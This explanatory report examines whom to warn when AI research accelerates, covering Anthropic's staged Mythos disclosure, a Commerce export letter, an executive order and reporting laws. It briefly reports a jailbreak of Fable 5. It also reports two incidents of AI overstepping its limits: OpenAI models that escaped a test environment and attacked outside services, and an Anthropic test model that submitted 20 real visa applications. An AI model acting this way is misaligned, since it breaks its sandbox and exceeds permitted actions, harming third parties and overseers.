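# Who should be told first when AI development speeds up: governments, legislatures, allies, developers and the public

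## What is an AI acceleration warning, and who could receive one?

An acceleration warning is a message that AI research is speeding up, or soon will, because AI systems now do much of it. Whoever has the evidence must decide whom to tell, and in what order: heads of government, regulators, legislators, allied states, competing developers or the public. This decision was mostly hypothetical until 2026, when leading American AI companies began publishing detailed measurements of how much of their research their models do.

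Suppose an AI company assesses each month how much of its research its models lead, meaning that a researcher gives a broad instruction, the model does most of the task, and the researcher approves the result. The share rises from 1% in March to 26% in August. The models' test scores are climbing nearly twice as fast as before. Nobody outside the company has used its newest models, and outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them.

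This roughly describes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2026. The percentages are the company's own, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites them as a sign of how quickly AI is taking over the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reported the faster climb in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

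AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, from a coding assistant to a research process with no people in it. Much of this happens through internal deployment, in which a company uses a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

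An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster than before because AI systems are improving AI systems. Better models do more and better research, which leads to still better models. Software matters most because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better chips must first be manufactured.

Whether such a loop sustains itself or fades depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Researchers measure this with r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, effort grows in step with efficiency. Progress then slows if r is below 1, keeps a steady pace if r equals 1, and speeds up for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three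 subfields of AI research. At those values, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

That calculation holds only if a company has automated all of its research, which none has done, and if nothing else slows progress, such as shortages of data, tasks that resist automation, or training runs that can take three months or more. The evidence on computing power is mixed. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion.

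### What a warning would rest on

The easiest sign to collect is the share of research that AI does, but it is also easy to misread. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. More code need not mean proportionally more progress. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, a project would run only five times as fast if AI made 80% of its work instantaneous, because the remaining fifth would take as long as before. Human review of all the new code has already become one such limit at Anthropic.

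Gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning reductions in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, measure acceleration more directly than the share of work done by AI, because they reflect what research produces and not just who does it. Outsiders struggle to calculate these gains because they rarely know what a company spent on a model. To estimate r properly, they would also need to know how the company divides its budget between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

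If research accelerates, the gap between internal and public models may widen. Toner and colleagues describe the result as a possible "major strategic surprise", in which research inside a company accelerates enormously but has few visible effects until the company's systems start to act in the world. A small example came in September 2026. Five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* recounts. Until then, the public had no way to know the model existed.

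The companies hold nearly all of these data. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either cover internal research use poorly or do not name the indicators that a company must report. So for now, an acceleration warning depends heavily on someone volunteering it.

### How strong the evidence is now

Anthropic's June publication reported test results as well as code counts. In one test, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The models were weaker at judgement. Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, but the models improved on a researcher's good choices only about 20% of the time. Anthropic wrote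 "We are not there yet", meaning that Claude could not design its own successor.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent running) for every workday of human labour. But more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures.

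Both companies have commercial interests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, notes that the June warning came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. He quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that it was "a genuine call to slow down". The suspicion is reasonable, and it makes outside measurement much more useful than another company statement.

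METR reported evidence of acceleration in November. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Globaia, a group that charts AI trends, reports that scores on a capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since.

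AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. The estimate is also less certain than the headlines suggested. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 once models from other laboratories are included in the trend. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, or that earlier models from other companies were better tuned to these particular tests.

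Other evidence suggests caution. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank) reported that, as of August 2026, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, had found no recent speed-up in general capabilities. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, did find an acceleration, but dated it to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and warned that it might not extend far beyond programming and mathematics. A later result slightly weakens the August finding. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored above the level that the earlier trend predicted. But one high score is weak evidence of a new trend. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard the group expects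 of an employee.

Together, this evidence makes a good case that one leading company is improving its models faster on tasks with clear answers, and that AI is a large part of the reason. It does not yet show a general speed-up across the industry. It also does not show that the speed-up is self-reinforcing, since a one-time jump would fit METR's data too.

Forecasts therefore vary widely. A simple METR model cited by IFP projects that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic speak of full automation by 2028. After METR's November assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast arrival of an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also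 getting harder to measure, so waiting for better evidence may not help much.

A different kind of doubt concerns what would follow from an acceleration. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects on society. A new drug still has to go through trials. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for them. (Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper did pass peer review, at a conference workshop.)

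If they are right, a warning is less a call for immediate action, and the people who run hospitals, courts and ministries need it at least as much as presidents do. The argument is weaker for computer attacks, which can do damage without institutions having to change first.

### Who might hold the evidence, and who might hear it

The holder is the person or body that has the confidential evidence and must decide whom to tell. This is usually the developer's executives and board, but it may also be an outside auditor or a government testing body, such as CAISI in the US Commerce Department or the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An intelligence agency might learn of an acceleration in a foreign laboratory. Employees also see a great deal, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 at the leading companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated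 AI development.

An organization with information about AI acceleration is not always free to share it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers could not check the redacted evidence for themselves.

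According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version of its August risk report, but allowed in the private version, which METR read, that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. This is an example of tiered disclosure, which means telling different audiences different amounts or telling them at different times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

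Six audiences could receive a warning, and each can do something with it that the others cannot.

- Heads of government can commit a whole state, and can speak to their counterparts in rival states. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has compared what may be needed to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported.
- Regulators, with the testing bodies that advise them, can check the evidence. They have technical staff, and where the law allows it they can demand records and impose conditions on a company.
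- Legislative intelligence committees can read secret material and question the executive about what it is doing with it. The narrowest such audience in the United States is the Gang of Eight, the leaders of both parties in both houses of Congress and of its two intelligence committees.
- Allied governments can act where the first government has no jurisdiction, for instance on exports of chip-making equipment, and their own institutes can provide a second measurement.
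- Other developers can look for the same signs in their own data and slow their own research. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in front.
- The public can vote and organise, and can judge whether everyone else on this list acted well. OpenAI gave informed public debate as its reason for publishing its September figures.

In June, Anthropic published first and planned to take the subject to lawmakers over the following months, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). A holder might prefer to tell governments first, since they can act and a public warning cannot be taken back. But a government might then classify the information, making it legally secret, with penalties for unauthorised disclosure. It might also securitize the issue, presenting it as a threat to survival so that people accept measures outside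 normal politics, or nationalize a company or project by taking ownership or effective control of it.

### Acceleration warnings and capability warnings

Most real cases so far have been capability warnings, which concern what a particular model can do, rather than acceleration warnings. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. The two kinds of warning can arrive close together. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* discusses Anthropic's June publication about the pace of research alongside a Commerce Department order from the same month to cut off all foreign nationals from the company's two newest models. The order did not address the pace of research.

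They are connected because faster research would bring dangerous abilities sooner. In IFP's most worrying scenarios, jumps the size of Mythos arrive every week or every day.

Still, an acceleration warning needs different handling from a report of a software flaw. A software company can reproduce and repair a reported flaw, and once users have installed the repair, much less needs to stay secret. An acceleration warning describes a rate, and the evidence for it is a trend drawn from staff surveys, computing records and the scores of unreleased models, so no single demonstration can settle whether it is correct. Its sensitive part is know-how that competitors could use, and there is no equivalent repair that would make this safe to publish.

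The remedies differ too, because restricting one model can leave a company's total use of computing power almost unchanged. On 7 August 2026, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. In the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. Researchers moved to other models, and increased computing power for those models offset about 85% of the drop.

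## What happened when Anthropic warned about its Mythos model in stages?

The closest real case of tiered disclosure in AI is Anthropic's release of its Mythos models between April and July 2026. The company told government officials and selected software firms about the first model before telling the public. Two months later it released a related model to everyone, and within three days the US government made the company withdraw it.

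### The April preview

By early April 2026, many of the companies Anthropic had chosen as partners had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that Anthropic had also briefed the Commerce Department, other senior federal officials and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. The National Security Agency received access to the model. At the time, Anthropic was suing the US government because the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of Claude.

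The public learned of the model on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The programme gave access to eleven named partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of these organisations were to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems before anyone else had a comparable tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

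The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

Anthropic also staged the release of information about the flaws. It published technical details only for flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The code reveals nothing about the document's contents, but once the document is published, anyone can check that the two match. Someone holding a warning that AI development was speeding up could use the same method to prove later what they had known and when.

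In April, the partners had the model, maintainers were learning about flaws in their own software, and the public knew that the model existed and roughly what it could do. The Next Web reports that a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement.

### How the White House reacted

Vice President JD Vance called the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft in April, prompted in part by a White House briefing on the latest models. According to the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026), Vance warned them that attacks using such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not cope.

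The Journal gave a fuller account in September, in *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). According to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which relays the Journal's account, the preview and staged rollout of Mythos led to days of urgent, round-the-clock calls. One senior official called it a "red flashing light". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that attacks using AI could destabilise the banking system.

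These accounts come from unnamed people, and by September the administration was divided. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* describes Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressing for more oversight and the adviser David Sacks pressing for less. Officials on either side had reasons to exaggerate or downplay the alarm. But the Journal's May report described much the same alarm only weeks after it happened, which makes the September version more believable.

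At first, the warning brought the company and the government closer. On 17 April, Bessent joined a meeting between Wiles and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported the meeting as a possible easing of the dispute. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial sector got the attention of Wiles, who did not usually deal with AI policy, and that she helped reopen contact with the company.

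### The dispute over a longer list

Anthropic then proposed giving access to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House objected, according to Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026), which quoted the Journal on 30 April. Officials asked the company to hold off but issued no order.

The Next Web reports that the White House had two reasons: more users meant more risk of misuse, and officials thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the service it already gave the government, including the NSA. The second reason has little to do with public safety. Anthropic had told the government early and given it access, and so had gained a customer with an interest in keeping the list of users short. The White House was also drafting a measure to help federal agencies get around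 the Pentagon's label and adopt Mythos.

The objection delayed the expansion by about five weeks. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations on 2 June, after what it called close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the government (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That was about twice as many as it had proposed in April. By then, the government had known about Mythos for at least two months and had used only persuasion.

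### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, a version of Mythos with safeguards intended to block dangerous requests, especially those involving cyberattacks. In the weeks before, Anthropic had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards, stayed restricted.

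Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic as well as a Glasswing partner, soon found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) and reported it to Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, the news reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials told him to take it to Bessent, and he did that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that other technology executives gave similar warnings.

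The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Unnamed officials said Amodei was unavailable when the White House called. But Anthropic said he was on the phone within 75 minutes, according to Fortune's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government* (2026). The company declined to withdraw Fable voluntarily, The Decoder reports. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

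The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world, without a licence from the department. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban included "deemed exports", a legal term for sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, so it applied to foreign customers living there and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

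Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. When Amodei called Lutnick that night and said the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the technical case for the directive. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read particular code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent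 process set out in law.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem small. The government did not publish its own evidence, so outsiders could not determine how serious the problem was.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can use these unpublished letters to inform a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China.

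Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

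The law firm found little precedent for applying either ground in this way. An earlier rule had covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whereas the letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote use, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it. The regulation is aimed at particular countries, but the letter applied to all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

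The public learned of this letter quickly because Axios reported it and Anthropic posted a statement the same day. Six days later, members of Congress were still relying on public accounts and conversations with experts to describe its legal basis, as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) shows. Because such letters are secret, a company that kept quiet about one could leave legislators and the public unaware of it for much longer.

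### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and, according to a US official quoted by Axios, wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and demanded more. If the official's account is right, the government's technical experts saw a real weakness, whatever one thinks of the letter. Agency heads approved the changes one by one over the next three weeks.

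The first release came on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, remained barred. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day.

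This arrangement closely resembled Project Glasswing, except that the Commerce Department now controlled the list. All the organisations on it were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department withdrew its restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic began working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more organisations, including some abroad.

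Chatham House criticised the reversals as bad for security and investment, and pointed out that blocking a model around the time of its release does not slow development at the frontier. That is broadly right, although in this case an order about hacking also restricted internal deployment. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally use Mythos 5 in their work. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, speculated that some people worried about AI's existential risks might welcome the order because it could slow development.

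### Did the early warning lead to government control?

The dates make it hard to treat this case as proof that private warnings lead to government control. Officials knew about Mythos before 7 April, and for two months they responded with calls, meetings and a request for delay. The binding order came only after Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, and its immediate trigger was a new finding from another company.

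But the earlier warning probably made the government quicker to act. Nolan reports growing unease in the national security agencies as Anthropic widened access to Mythos. Bessent was already leading the administration's response and had spent weeks worrying about this kind of attack when Jassy's news reached him. The order followed about a day later. Other motives may have contributed. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access.

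Some critics blamed the order more on Anthropic's public statements than on its private briefings. The company had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". On this view, more restrained public statements would have made the order less likely, while skipping the private briefings would have changed little.

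Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon makes the case even harder to interpret. Kahn reports that some observers saw the directive as further punishment for a company the administration already disliked, and Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. The treatment of OpenAI suggests that hostility was only part of the explanation. OpenAI had no comparable dispute and had consulted the administration before previewing its own cyber model, yet it still limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government went further with Anthropic, issuing an order backed by criminal penalties.

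A case about hacking is also a limited guide to acceleration. Officials could understand the consequences of an attack on a bank. Amazon could demonstrate the jailbreak, and CAISI and the NSA could test whether Anthropic had fixed it, which gave the government a natural point at which to lift its restrictions. But if a government imposed controls because of evidence that research was speeding up, officials would have to decide what counted as safe enough to remove them, and there is no agreed test for that.

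Anthropic also issued a warning about acceleration during these months, but not in stages. On 4 June, eight days before the directive, it published its report on AI systems building their successors. CFR considered the report arguably more important than the dispute over Mythos, but the order did not address its subject. This is only one comparison, and the department had little time to consider the report, but it is some evidence that officials act faster on a specific threat to a bank than on a trend in research.

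### Time to repair software, and who received it

The argument for the staged release is that it gave defenders a head start, whereas a general release on 7 April would have given attackers and defenders the tool on the same day. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the restriction for this reason. By early June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Finding a flaw does not repair it, so the figure is a better measure of the size of the problem than of the protection gained.

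The value of the delay also depends on how far ahead of other models Mythos was. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. This weakens the claim that attackers lacked similar tools but does not refute it, because recognising one known flaw is easier than finding thousands of unknown ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", but thought that the people panicking about its implications were right.

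Critics of Glasswing objected that a single company had decided who would get this protection. The launch announcement described the recipients as organisations that build or maintain critical software. That is a good reason to include them, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose them over the many others that fit the description. Of the eleven named partners, one was part of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and another was Google, which develops competing models. All eleven were based in the United States, and a hospital in another country might reasonably have preferred that its own government's cybersecurity agency come first.

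Repairs to widely used software also protect people who never had access to the model. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small hospital benefits once it installs the update. This works less well for software that a bank or a water plant has built for itself, and those were the kinds of targets that worried Vance. An acceleration warning offers even less of this benefit because it comes with no repair to pass on.

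On 23 April, OpenAI took a broader approach by offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model less capable than Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, to thousands of vetted defenders. More organisations could protect themselves this way, but access could also leak from more places.

Anthropic had conceded at the launch that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might be better suited to such work in the medium term. Lutnick's list in June did not meet that standard, because it moved the choice from a company to a cabinet secretary, who could change the list at will. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, and said existing Glasswing members would move into it. Organisations no longer have to wait for an invitation, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

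## What happens when regulators and heads of government hear first?

The White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) were all involved in the dispute over Fable 5. So a holder who decides to tell the government still has to choose an office. These offices differ in what their staff understand, what they can order, how they keep secrets and how free they are to disagree with the president.

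### Comparing the recipients

The table compares four kinds of recipient, with an American example of each. CAISSI is the new name for CAISI.

| Recipient | Expertise | Power to act | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body (CAISSI) | Evaluating advanced models | Can advise, but not give orders | Agreements with developers protect their data | Part of the Commerce Department, with no permanent head |
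| Civilian regulator (the Commerce Department's export-control bureau) | Trade, chips and export law | Can demand licences and impose penalties | Can act through unpublished letters | Under a cabinet secretary |
| Intelligence agency (NSA) | Hacking, code-breaking and foreign intelligence | Decides which models the June order covers, but does not regulate companies | Works mostly in secret | Part of the Pentagon |
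| Head of government's office (the White House) | Few technical staff | Can direct the other three and speak to foreign leaders | Chooses what to publish | Staff serve the president |

Officials with the power to act on a warning that AI development is speeding up need someone else to check it, and the people best able to do that have little power themselves. This was manageable when the warning was about a jailbreak, but a presidential adviser has no quick way to tell whether research has really sped up or the company has just changed how it measures progress.

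IFP proposes to close this gap by making the testing centre the government's hub for AI expertise. The centre's staff would evaluate models and pass their findings to the agencies responsible for each danger, such as the Treasury for financial risks and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biological ones. Some would work inside the AI companies. The centre would then have its own evidence, so the government would depend less on companies' willingness to share theirs.

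The centre is far too small for this today. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP recommends at least $84 million and a staff of 184.

All four American recipients also answer to the same president, so although each brings different expertise, a holder who warns all of them does not get four independent judgements.

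### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary process for developers to show the government unreleased models. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides based on a classified test of the model's "advanced cyber capabilities", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and others at the Pentagon.

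If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order calls for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property, safeguards against insiders and limits on disclosure. It leaves the terms to a later framework, which the government has not published. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked could not sue based on the order alone.

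The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, makes the decision. Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and the public cannot comment on them as it usually can on federal standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

The order bars agencies from using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. This gives developers limited protection, because another clause preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Anthropic's models. Ropes & Gray also warns that a voluntary scheme can become an expectation once most of the industry has joined.

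Officials had disagreed about how far to go. In May, the White House was considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. Economic advisers worried about delays, and national security officials worried about a major attack.

Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House then invited AI executives to the signing of a nearly identical order, but cancelled the event after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, which the June order reduced to 30.

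Critics attacked the order from both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and expected officials to use it to extend their control. Both could be right, because the order requires little of developers but gives the security agencies a permanent role.

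The order has two gaps that could prevent a warning about acceleration. Its test measures hacking ability, so a company could find that its research had doubled in speed and still have nothing to submit. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release to partners, and a company that keeps a model for its own research may never plan such a release.

The NSA might see the relevant models anyway, because a model that can do AI research is probably good at programming and therefore at hacking. But the agency would measure what the model can break into, not how much of the company's research it does.

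### Where reporting laws would send a warning

IFP describes two bills in Congress that would send more of this information to the federal government. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, developers would periodically give the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A speed-up in research would appear in the summaries only if the developer judged that it created a catastrophic risk.

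The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, addresses the subject more directly. It would require a report to the government when an internal model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The word "unprompted" could exclude most current uses of AI in that research. Anthropic's researchers still prompt their models, so a literal reading might not require a report even when AI leads a large share of the work.

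Under California's SB 53, which is already law, companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The law does not require them to disclose anything specific to automated research. IFP notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have made OpenAI disclose an incident in July in which several of its unreleased models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside services.

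In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The rules apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Developers could also notify the Super Intelligence Force, a federal AI task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Force. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

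The Super Intelligence Force is chartered to plan for AI-enabled threats to society "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, lists its three vice chairs as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The vice president and the defence and treasury secretaries are also members. One message to the Force could therefore reach most of the officials who would decide on a response.

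The Force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the Force's first work in mid-October, so the report should arrive in February 2027. It will also cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches, with recommendations for using agencies' existing powers.

The Force took on a reporting role within a week of its creation. On Thursday 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but went looking for the real one when the practice version failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic told the Force on Friday and published its own account late that evening.

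The Force responded the same day that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so was "not optional". The Force did not name any penalties (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). At its first formal meeting a few days later, it asked Michael to design a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents.

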